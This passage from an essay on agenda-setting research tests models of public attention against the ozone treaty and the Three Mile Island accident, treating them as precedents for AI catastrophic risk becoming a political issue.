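Researchers can use government budgets to test for bursts without choosing famous examples. If governments responded to problems smoothly, and many small, independent pressures pushed each program's budget up or down, the yearly changes would roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In real budgets, the changes cluster much more tightly around zero, and far more of them are extreme than a normal distribution would predict.

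An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 50 programs each have 20 yearly budget changes, for a total of 1,000. Relative to average growth, 900 of the changes are 2 percentage points, 80 are 10 points and 20 are 40 points, with as many increases as cuts. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 6.6 points. The table compares these changes with a normal distribution that has the same spread.

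| Size of yearly change, up or down | Invented budgets | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 points | 900 | about 350 |
| 3 to 20 points | 80 | about 650 |
| Over 20 points | 20 | 2 or 3 |

The invented budgets have far fewer moderate changes than the normal distribution, and more small and large ones. A change of 40 points or more would occur about once in 700 million tries under the normal distribution, but it occurs 20 times in 1,000 in the invented budgets.

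Statisticians summarize this shape with a number called kurtosis. If *d* is the distance of each change from the average, then

kurtosis = average of *d*⁴ ÷ (average of *d*²)²

Raising the distances to the fourth power gives extreme values a lot of weight. The invented budgets have a kurtosis of about 27, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) links such "fat-tailed" distributions to how people process information and how hard it is for institutions to act. Officials can deal with only a few problems at a time, so they ignore most warnings and leave budgets nearly unchanged while the neglected problems get worse. When one of these problems finally gets attention, officials have years of neglect to make up for, so the change is large.

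The distribution is good evidence against smooth adjustment, but weaker evidence for this explanation. A war can multiply military spending without any previous neglect. Fat tails can also come from combining different kinds of program. Suppose changes in each program are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point for half of the programs and 10 points for the other half. Neither group has bursts, but the kurtosis of the two together is 5.9.

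Researchers can deal with the second problem by examining similar programs separately. They can also test whether the tails are fatter in institutions where it is harder to act, as Jones and Baumgartner's explanation implies. The first problem requires a measure of how bad conditions really were, which is much harder to get.

### Why attention fades

In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described a five-stage cycle of public attention that ends with most of the problem still unsolved. In the first stage, conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. In the second, something such as a dramatic series of events makes people aware of the problem, and they become frightened but also confident that the country can solve it. In the third, they gradually learn what a solution would cost and that many people benefit from what causes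 the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Interest declines in the fourth stage as people get discouraged, bored or too anxious to think about the problem, and by then a newer issue is usually gaining attention. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention.

Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems with three features: most people don't suffer from them personally, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from whatever causes them, and they aren't, or are no longer, exciting to watch. Most people do suffer from inflation, which helps explain why the economy keeps returning to the top of Gallup's list. The risk of an AI catastrophe is an extreme case of the first feature, because nobody suffers from the catastrophe until it happens. By Downs's reasoning, the public should easily lose interest in that risk.

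Institutions created during a surge of attention usually survive it. The Office of Economic Opportunity, established early in the American "War on Poverty", continued to run programs after poverty had faded as a central issue. Downs therefore predicted that a problem that has been through the cycle will on average get more attention than one that hasn't.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this with 2,071 cases in which the American government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization between March 1933 and July 1982. Peters and Hogwood sorted the cases by policy area and identified the busiest decade in each. Almost every area had a clear peak. The peaks came at different times, either while public concern was highest or just afterwards. In five areas that they singled out, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before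 it.

That average needs some correction. One of the five areas is education, but its activity peaked in the 1970s, so the data include no later decade to compare. Peters and Hogwood also left housing out of the five, although it peaked in the 1940s. Their decades differ in length too, as the "1930s" last less than seven years and the "1970s" run until the middle of 1982. Dividing their counts by the number of years gives these rates:

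| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before | Changes per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Housing | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Activity increased in three areas and decreased in two. The Cold War also explains the defense figure better than any lasting effect of earlier public attention does. Downs's prediction seems right for welfare, but this isn't strong evidence for a general rule.

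Counts of organizations are also an imperfect measure of policy. Peters and Hogwood mention that the Army Corps of Engineers greatly changed its approach to the environment without significantly changing its structure.

### How well do the models predict?

The main criticism of all these models is that they explain surges in attention after the fact much better than they predict them. Once an issue has become prominent, a historian can nearly always find an event that preceded it, an entrepreneur who promoted it and a ready solution, but many forgotten issues had these things as well.

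Campaigners who look only at issues that became prominent can greatly overestimate how much organized entrepreneurs help. Suppose a researcher studies 40 issues that suddenly became prominent and finds entrepreneurs behind 36 of them, or 90%. Suppose also that another 400 issues never became prominent, and 340 of those, or 85%, had entrepreneurs too. Then an issue with entrepreneurs had about a 10% chance of becoming prominent, and an issue without them had about a 6% chance, so entrepreneurs might help a little.

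One good reply from defenders of the models is that a theory can be useful without predicting dates. Seismologists can't say when the next large earthquake will strike, but they know roughly how often large ones occur and where. Similarly, the budget evidence supports a claim about how often bursts occur, and a normal distribution of budget changes would have refuted that claim.

Another reply is that the models make conditional predictions. Kingdon's model implies that a surge of attention will usually achieve little if nobody has a solution ready, and a researcher can look for cases where such a surge achieved a lot anyway. People can also use the models to decide which obstacle to work on. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses research on agenda-setting to recommend four strategies to policymakers, depending on the problem, the policy and the political context,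 and claims only that these improve their chances of success.

These replies justify using the models to identify what an issue lacks, but not to make confident forecasts. They also don't show how much each condition matters, which would require comparing issues that suddenly gained attention with similar ones that didn't.

### The candidate conditions

Together, the models suggest seven conditions that help a problem become a mass political issue. Nobody has shown that all seven are necessary, or that together they are enough. To avoid hindsight bias, an observer should look for each condition before attention rises or, for the triggering event, before its political effects are known.

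1. A triggering event: something sudden happens, the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time, and people take it as a sign of worse to come.
2. Organized entrepreneurs: people with time, money or a reputation to invest are already working on the problem.
3. A frame with a victim and a culprit: an ordinary person can say who is getting hurt and who is to blame.
4. An available solution: someone has drafted a measure that officials could adopt quickly, at a cost the public would accept.
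5. Elite disagreement: experts, officials or companies that manage the risk are arguing about it in public.
6. A receptive venue: a legislature, court, agency or local electorate is willing to hear the critics and has the power to act.
7. Room on the agenda: no war, recession or other large conflict is taking up most of the public's attention.

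## How did the ozone layer go from a chemistry paper to a treaty?

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed an agreement to halve their use of a profitable family of chemicals. Scientists had predicted that the chemicals would cause great harm, but nobody could name anyone they had killed. That makes the ozone treaty one of the better precedents for AI catastrophic risk and a good first test of the seven conditions.

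### A prediction about spray cans

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are nonflammable, barely toxic synthetic gases that companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. Annual sales of spray cans powered by CFCs had reached 2.3 billion by 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*.

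Two chemists in California, Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), argued that the stability of CFCs was itself a danger. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upward until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet radiation splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then take part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

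ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single one can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

In 1974 ozone loss was a prediction from chemistry, and nobody had measured it. But that September Molina and Rowland publicly called for a ban on CFCs, newspapers took up the story, and Americans began to buy fewer spray cans. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that Americans cut their demand for spray cans by more than half. Much of that drop came before the federal government banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans in 1978.

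Giving up spray cans was easy because the same shops sold roll-on deodorants and pump sprays. It is less clear how much of the fall in CFC use came from fear for the ozone layer. Other propellants were cheaper than CFCs, so manufacturers also had a financial reason to switch once customers started asking questions.

### The lull

Interest faded soon after the ban. Spray cans were the best-known use of CFCs, so Americans could reasonably think that their government had dealt with the problem. But CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foams, and production for those uses kept growing.

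The science also became less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. It lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and to 2–4% in 1984. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Reagan shelved a plan for wider limits, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its search for substitutes. This looks like the decline in Downs's cycle of attention, except that the lower estimates gave people a better reason than boredom to lose interest.

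A few people kept working on the problem. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for not following up on its own plan, and the settlement required the agency to decide on further limits by late 1987. The United Nations Environment Programme ran the talks that produced the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The convention provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs, which disappointed many people, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the Canadian policy institute IISD. The United States and its allies wanted every country to ban CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community wanted to cap production capacity. Each side proposed what it had already done at home. They agreed to keep negotiating and aimed to adopt binding limits in 1987.

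### A hole in a shield

In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. They noted that models had predicted only small changes for at least the next decade. In *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, Solomon, Garcia and colleagues put the spring loss at one research station at about 30%.

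The report had what Kasperson and colleagues call signal value. The ozone losses were far from any city and hadn't visibly hurt anyone, but they showed that the experts' models had missed something very large. NASA then produced satellite maps of the thinned area, which was about the size of the continental United States, and people began to call it a hole.

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argues that this image does much to explain why the ozone hole produced some public understanding and concern when climate change did not. Ungar assumes that most people know little science and have few reasons to learn more, so they mainly pick up ideas that fit something they already know. Anyone who had watched a spaceship lose its shields in a film could picture deadly rays coming through a hole in the ozone layer. The danger also seemed immediate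 and had to do with everyday things such as sunburn. Climate change had no equally good image, because the closest one, a greenhouse, is a pleasant place.

This convincingly explains why the hole caught the public's attention, but not the earlier consumer reaction. The fear of skin cancer and the link to a familiar product were enough to make Americans give up spray cans a decade before anyone talked about a hole.

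A vivid image can also spread much further than the science behind it. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* (Meira Cartea, 2016) reports that eight in ten Spaniards thought the ozone hole was the key physical cause of climate change. People who believe this would probably support a ban on CFCs, but they might also think the ban had solved climate change.

### Did the hole cause the treaty?

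The dates fit the usual account of the Montreal Protocol less well than one might expect. In that account, scientists found a hole in the ozone layer and frightened governments into signing the treaty two years later. IISD gives a version of this, writing that the discovery spurred governments on.

| Date | What governments agreed | What scientists knew about the Antarctic losses |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention: research, but no limits | Farman and colleagues had not yet published |
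| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: halve CFC use by the late 1990s | The losses were real, but scientists disputed the cause |
| June 1990 | London: end CFC production by 2000 | CFCs were the main cause |
| November 1992 | Copenhagen: end it by 1996 | Ozone was also thinning outside Antarctica |

(The deadlines are those for rich countries.)

In 1987, scientists still seriously disagreed about what was causing the ozone losses over Antarctica. Bowman (1986) had used satellite data to argue that changes in stratospheric circulation contributed to them. Other scientists suspected nitrogen oxides produced by solar activity, a theory still discussed alongside the others in a 1988 assessment hosted by the US agency NOAA. Research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987 found the strongest evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible, but NASA announced the first results two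 weeks after the treaty was signed in Montreal.

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, rejects the idea that the discovery of the ozone hole started the treaty process. Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee that the treaty was "not a response to harmful developments or events" and that it rested on theories rather than proven facts. As a negotiator, he has reason to favor accounts in which negotiation matters, but the timing supports him, since governments had set themselves the target of 1987 before the British team published its findings on the hole.

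Political scientists who agree that the ozone hole didn't start the process disagree about why it succeeded. Peter Haas, in a 1992 article on banning CFCs, credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who shared a view of the danger and got it adopted as American policy. But much of this network already existed in the early 1980s, when it was getting nowhere. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), explains the timing better by giving more weight to a large international scientific assessment published in 1986, which made it hard to keep claiming that the growth of CFCs was safe.

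Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the ozone hole mattered even though negotiators kept it out of their formal calculations, because it made people willing to act on the worst plausible case instead of waiting for certainty. The models of 1986 still predicted fairly slow ozone losses, and someone who relied on them alone could have defended freezing CFC production instead of halving it.

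One episode suggests that fear of public opinion played some part. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, preferred hats, sunglasses and sunscreen to new regulation. Hodel disputed the reports, but the idea was widely ridiculed, and within weeks Reagan had approved a strong negotiating position. The ridicule depended on ordinary people understanding the problem, but not necessarily on the ozone hole, since most people already knew that too much sun can cause skin cancer.

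Governments would most likely have agreed to some limit without the hole, though perhaps a weaker or later one. The hole's influence on the agreements of 1990 and 1992 is much clearer, because by then scientists had linked it to CFCs.

### Why industry gave way

A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies fought regulation for years. But Falkner (2005) argues that business support for regulation was a key reason for the treaty's success, and sees global corporations as part of the solution as well as the problem.

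DuPont and the main industry lobby backed an international limit in 1986. By then, the lawsuit against the EPA had made new American rules likely. Those rules alone would have put American producers at a disadvantage to their European rivals, whereas a treaty would bind both. DuPont also expected to be able to make substitutes within several years, but they would cost more than CFCs, so there would be no market for them until CFCs were limited.

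The threat of regulation helped to produce the CFC substitutes, so their development does not by itself explain the treaty. DuPont had neglected substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and returned to them when it seemed likely. Even after the treaty was signed, the company's chairman told senators on March 4, 1988 that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. An international panel then reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too, and on March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

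CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, which made them easier to give up. A company that makes nothing but AI systems would find it much harder to give up its most powerful ones.

Washington also had a strong economic case. Sunstein reproduces EPA estimates from 1988 of what the limits would mean for the United States:

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| All parties follow the treaty | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
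| The US acts alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |

On these figures, the benefits of the treaty were about 170 times the costs, and the benefits to the United States would have far exceeded its costs even if it had acted alone. Most of the benefits came from cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, so the estimate depends heavily on how one values the lives of people not yet born. Even if the EPA overestimated the benefits tenfold, they would still be 17 times the costs. The EPA published these estimates after the signing, but the president's economic advisers had reached a similar conclusion during the negotiations.

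### A treaty that governments could tighten

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 covered five CFCs and three halons, related gases used to put out fires. In an oral history recorded by the diplomatic archive ADST, an American negotiator recalls that delegates chose these eight chemicals as the starting point for the talks. The parties agreed to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country could not profit by refusing to join. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply.

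Everyone involved could work out that halving CFC use would not be enough. If *E* is the amount emitted each year, *C* the amount already in the atmosphere and *τ* the average number of years a molecule survives there, then

yearly change in *C* = *E* − *C*/*τ*

Suppose the world emits 100 units a year, the atmosphere already holds 1,500 units, and a molecule lasts 100 years. Only 15 units break down each year, so the total grows by 85. Halving emissions still leaves the total growing by 35 units a year. To stop the growth, the world would have to cut emissions by 85%, to 15 units a year. The EPA's estimate for the real atmosphere was about the same percentage.

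The first treaty was therefore inadequate, but its designers had made it easy to correct. Panels of scientists and engineers would review the evidence at least every four years, and the parties could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list without new ratification. Adding chemicals required a formal amendment. The parties used both procedures repeatedly. In 1990 they also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The UN's Ozone Secretariat reports that at a meeting in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund over the next three years, of which $360 million is new money.

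### Did it work?

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of whether the treaty is working. In 2025 the hole was one of the smallest in decades. The UN's weather agency puts that year's greatest ozone shortfall at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO 2026). A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes this to unusually strong and persistent winds around Antarctica, and quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

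Those levels are a better test. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

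The treaty's main weakness is an exemption from 1987. Companies may still make ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstocks, ingredients for making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that little would escape. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical leakage at 3.6% of production, compared with the 0.5% that experts assumed in the 1990s. Feedstock use also grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 instead of shrinking. If this continues, chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066. Ozone itself should recover there sooner, partly because greenhouse gases cool the upper stratosphere and slow the reactions that destroy it.

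A seven-year delay matters, but it is small compared with the damage the treaty prevented. In 2016 the parties went beyond ozone depletion and agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes for CFCs that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that world production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons peaked in 2023.

### Which conditions were present?

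The consumer reaction of the 1970s and the treaty of 1987 were separate successes, and the conditions differed somewhat.

| Condition | Spray cans, 1974–78 | Treaty, 1985–87 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | No, only a scientific prediction | Partly: the hole, with its cause in dispute |
| Organized entrepreneurs | Yes: the two chemists and environmental groups | Yes: UN and EPA officials, and environmental groups |
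| Victim and culprit | Yes: anyone with skin, and spray cans | Yes, though the products were less familiar |
| Available solution | Yes: pumps, roll-ons and other propellants | Yes: limits on production, with substitutes expected |
| Elite disagreement | Yes: scientists against industry | Yes: within the Reagan administration, and between America and Europe |
| Receptive venue | Yes: shops, states and federal agencies | Yes: a court and the UN talks |
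| Room on the agenda | Doubtful, given inflation and Watergate | Unclear |

Yet ozone never became a mass political issue by the three-part test. In the 1980s, Americans rarely named the environment as the country's most important problem, and candidates hardly competed over CFCs. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a strong treaty in June 1987 and later ratified the agreement unanimously. Public concern still helped by shrinking the market for spray cans and making it embarrassing for an official to recommend sunglasses as a response to ozone loss. This may be why the crowded political agenda of the 1970s did so little to hinder action on ozone. Shoppers who worried much more about inflation could still switch from spray deodorant to a roll-on.

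## What did the Three Mile Island accident change?

Governments limited CFCs before anyone could point to a disaster, but the American nuclear industry came much closer to one on March 28, 1979, when part of a reactor melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The accident was sudden, rare and frightening, and the public heard about it within hours, so it closely fits the definition of a focusing event. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, although many people think it ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States. It had clearer effects on how companies ran their existing plants and on the cost of those they were still building.

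### What went wrong

A reactor's core keeps producing heat after shutdown, so water has to keep flowing through it. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve then failed to close, and cooling water began to escape.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that control room instruments showed the valve as closed, and that no instrument measured how much water covered the core. The operators relied instead on the water level in a connected tank. That level was high, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. About half of it melted, according to *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the NRC. Engineers didn't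 find good evidence of melting until 1985.

The building around the reactor held nearly all of the most dangerous material. The core contained about 64 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, which can cause thyroid cancer, and fewer than 20 curies escaped. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray and 100 to 125 a year from natural sources. In May 1979 a federal team projected about one extra fatal cancer within 50 miles of the plant, too few for any health study to detect in a population that size.

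Researchers still disagreed about whether the accident had caused cancer. In 1990 a Columbia University team found no convincing link. In 1997 Steve Wing and colleagues reanalyzed the same data and concluded that radiation had increased leukemia and lung cancer. Evelyn Talbott's team at the University of Pittsburgh followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant, and by 1998 had found almost no difference between observed and expected cancer deaths. The official estimate seems more likely to be right, because Wing's conclusion implies that much more radiation escaped than the monitors recorded. There was stronger evidence that the accident had caused mental distress.

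### Why people were so alarmed

Officials' confusion explains the alarm better than the radiation does. On Thursday, the day after the accident, people near the plant heard that the danger was over. On Friday Pennsylvania's governor, Dick Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and an estimated 144,000 people left the area. Over the weekend, people heard reports that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, a fear that turned out to be based on a mistake. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, compared himself and Thornburgh to "a couple of blind men staggering around".

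Walker argues in the officials' defense that they put public safety first and had poor information. But he points out that they would have ordered a full evacuation if they had known the core had melted. People who distrusted the reassurances were therefore right about how little the experts knew, even if they overestimated the harm to their own health. This is what Kasperson and colleagues mean by signal value.

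*The China Syndrome* had prepared people to suspect a cover-up. The film opened in more than 600 theaters on March 16, 1979, twelve days before the accident. In it, a television reporter witnesses a near-meltdown that the utility dismisses as a routine malfunction. A physicist warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable.

The film's effect is hard to separate from the accident's because the two came so close together. In polls, majorities consistently accused the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, of concealing the danger, but the company itself had given people reason to think so. In a survey of 1,500 households that summer, 60% called its public statements totally useless and 11% found them useful.

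### Public opinion before and after

Comparing polls from before and after the accident can easily exaggerate its effect. In July 1977, a New York Times–CBS poll found 69% in favor of building more nuclear plants and 21% against. When the pollsters repeated the question a week after the accident, 46% were in favor and 41% against. Opinion could have changed at any time in the 21 months between the polls, and on a related question most of the change came early in that period, before the accident.

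| Poll | Would accept a nuclear plant in their community | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times–CBS, July 1977 | 55% | 33% |
| Harris, October 1978 | 35% | 56% |
| New York Times–CBS, April 1979 | 38% | 56% |

Judging by the middle row, most Americans seem to have turned against having a plant nearby at least five months before the accident. Without that row, the accident would seem to have changed their minds. The two pollsters may have worded the question differently, but probably not enough to explain a 20-point drop.

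The accident caused a jump in opposition to building more plants anywhere. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls from the following months. In the Harris series, supporters of building more plants had a 26-point lead in October 1978 and a 1-point lead just after the accident. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August 1979, disappeared again in the fall, around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident, and was 12 points in January 1980. A little over half of the initial loss therefore remained after nine months. Renewed bad publicity could apparently reduce the lead about as much as the accident itself had.

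Most people did not give up on nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident. The share calling plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points. Between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% objected to new licenses if the government insisted on better safety standards. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a poll in which 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power and another 42% said it had made no difference.

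The longer decline in support lasted well into the 1980s. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa, who reviewed three decades of polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, describes a large majority in favor before Three Mile Island, ambivalence after it, and a large majority against after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* gives a similar account, in which support stayed well above 50% until the 1979 accident. Langer Research (2011) puts support for new plants at 61% in the mid-1970s and at a low of 19% in May 1986, when Chernobyl was still in the news. But opposition was still high long afterward, with 60% against new plants and 26% in favor in 1999.

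Support for nuclear power has since recovered. Gallup (2019) found Americans split 49% to 49% on its use, and Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion 2026* (2026) reports 77% in favor and 23% opposed. The Bisconti figures include no undecided respondents, though about two-thirds of the sample held no strong opinion either way. People are also more willing to support nuclear power in general than a plant near their home. In October 1978, 57% of Harris's respondents favored building more plants, but only 35% would accept one in their community.

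### Did the accident end nuclear expansion?

American utilities ordered 39 reactors in 1972 and a record 44 in 1973, but only 11 from 1975 through 1978. Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* reports that the last order came in 1978, the year before the accident, and that utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

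The main reason was that the country needed less electricity than utilities had expected. Demand had been growing by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973, and then growth slowed to around 3%. Take a utility with a peak demand of 1,000 megawatts and ten years to build new plants:

1,000 × 1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1,970 megawatts

1,000 × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1,340 megawatts

If the utility planned for 7% growth in demand and got 3%, it would have about 630 megawatts of excess capacity, more than half that of a large reactor. Something like this happened nationally. Utilities usually aim to have 15% to 20% more capacity than their peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30% to 41% more. Inflation had also made borrowing expensive, which hurt nuclear plants most because so much of their cost comes before they sell any power.

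Politics had also turned against the nuclear industry before the accident. Baumgartner and Jones coded articles and congressional hearings on nuclear power as favorable or critical, and found that both had become mostly critical before 1979. They used material like the sources Baumgartner lists in *Agendas and Instability*, which include an index of popular magazines, the New York Times and congressional records.

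Critics had worked hard to get this attention. In November 1972 the leaders of the Union of Concerned Scientists, disappointed by how little coverage their warnings about meltdowns had received, asked the consumer advocate Ralph Nader to join them. They were doing what Schattschneider says the losing side in a conflict does, which is to bring in more people. About 40 reporters came to their joint press conference two months later. In 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division and publicly denounced the technology. When the accident happened, critics with contacts in the press were ready to explain what it meant.

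The best argument that the accident was still a cause is about the reactors that might have been built later. *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* argues that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and held back innovation. It estimates that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. But it starts from a goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, which the Department of Energy had given up on before the accident. By 1978 the department expected 500 at most, and perhaps only 200.

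Cohen and Lichter argued in *Nuclear Power* (1983) that activists and the media had taken control of the issue from experts, and that this was the main reason for the lack of new reactor orders. That may help explain why orders didn't recover. But it explains their collapse less well, because the country would not have needed many more power plants in 1980 even if the public had strongly supported nuclear power.

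Koomey thinks the other problems together did more than the accident to prevent new orders. This seems right at least for the first half of the 1980s, when utilities had far too much capacity and interest rates had peaked at around 20%. The accident's effect on later orders is unclear, partly because Chernobyl followed. The accident also didn't stop companies from finishing many of the reactors they had already started. By 1990 they had brought more than 100 into service, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*.

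### The policy response

Nuclear power nearly became a mass political issue in 1979. On May 6 a rally in Washington drew an estimated 65,000 to 75,000 people, more than any earlier American demonstration against nuclear power. President Carter's advisers worried that Senator Edward Kennedy or Governor Jerry Brown of California would use the issue to challenge him for the Democratic nomination. But drivers were worried about gasoline supplies that summer, and Carter decided the country could not do without nuclear power or stop building plants for long.

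Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny. None of its members was known for strong views on nuclear power. The commission reported in October 1979 that equipment failures had started the accident but that people had made it serious. The operators' training was shallow, and their control room was confusing. A similar valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator stopped the leak in time, but neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the NRC effectively warned other plants.

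The Kemeny Commission made 44 recommendations, and the White House fully endorsed 38. A proposal to stop issuing construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority of the commissioners. The commission recommended replacing the NRC's five-member leadership with a single administrator, but Carter's staff opposed the idea and leading members of Congress had no interest in it.

The NRC briefly stopped issuing licenses while it worked out new rules. It required better instruments, stricter training and direct telephone lines from every plant to its headquarters, and it expanded a program that stationed inspectors at plants. It also began requiring an approved emergency plan before licensing a new plant. This requirement gave local governments something close to a veto. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant, and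 refused to take part in emergency planning. New York State supported the county, and the finished plant never went into commercial operation.

Utilities also began to police each other. Their executives saw that one badly run plant could ruin them all, and they wanted to limit the NRC's involvement in management. They founded and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which started work in January 1980. It sets standards, inspects plants and rates them, and executives of poorly rated plants have to face their peers. Walker quotes a scholar who called this "management by embarrassment". After the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 because operators routinely slept on duty, INPO also pressured the company's board into replacing its top executives. But INPO keeps its plant ratings private, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict it is.

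### Safer plants, more expensive plants

American plants have run much better since the reforms. From the mid-1980s they had fewer emergency shutdowns and safety system failures, and workers received less radiation. The American Nuclear Society's *Public Opinion Has Changed, So Has Nuclear Power* shows plants' electricity output rising from a little over 60% of capacity around 1979 to about 90% in the 2000s. The comparison leaves out reactors that had closed by 2010, which were probably not the best ones, and a plant can run reliably without being safe.

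No American power reactor has melted down since the accident, in more than 4,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). If each reactor had a 1-in-500 chance of melting down every year, about eight meltdowns would be expected, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 3,000. So the risk was almost certainly lower. This doesn't prove that the reforms reduced it, because one meltdown in the few hundred reactor-years up to 1979 is too little evidence to establish what the risk had been.

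There was also a serious near miss in 2002, after the NRC and INPO had been inspecting plants under the new system for two decades. Workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where a valve had stuck in 1977, found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining.

The new rules also made some plants more expensive. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* calls changes to safety rules during construction the best-documented reason for rising American costs, and cites a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus of reactors that were half-built in 1979. Koomey's data on construction times partly support this. The shortest construction time was around five years for reactors begun between 1966 and 1972, rose for those begun in 1973, and peaked for those begun in 1974. The 1974 reactors may have been just far enough along that meeting new requirements meant tearing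 out completed work.

But reactor costs were rising quickly before the accident, and companies had started building many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, though none had an accident like Three Mile Island. AEI replies that China later reduced its costs, so they don't have to rise everywhere.

Nobody can neatly divide the extra cost between the accident and the economy, because high interest rates made regulatory delays more expensive. Suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion for a half-built plant, and new rules delay it by two years. The delay adds about $166 million to the debt at 8% interest and about $322 million at 15%. The $156 million difference results from both the delay and the higher rate. Some of the extra cost also paid for precautions that the industry should already have been taking.

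### Chernobyl and Fukushima

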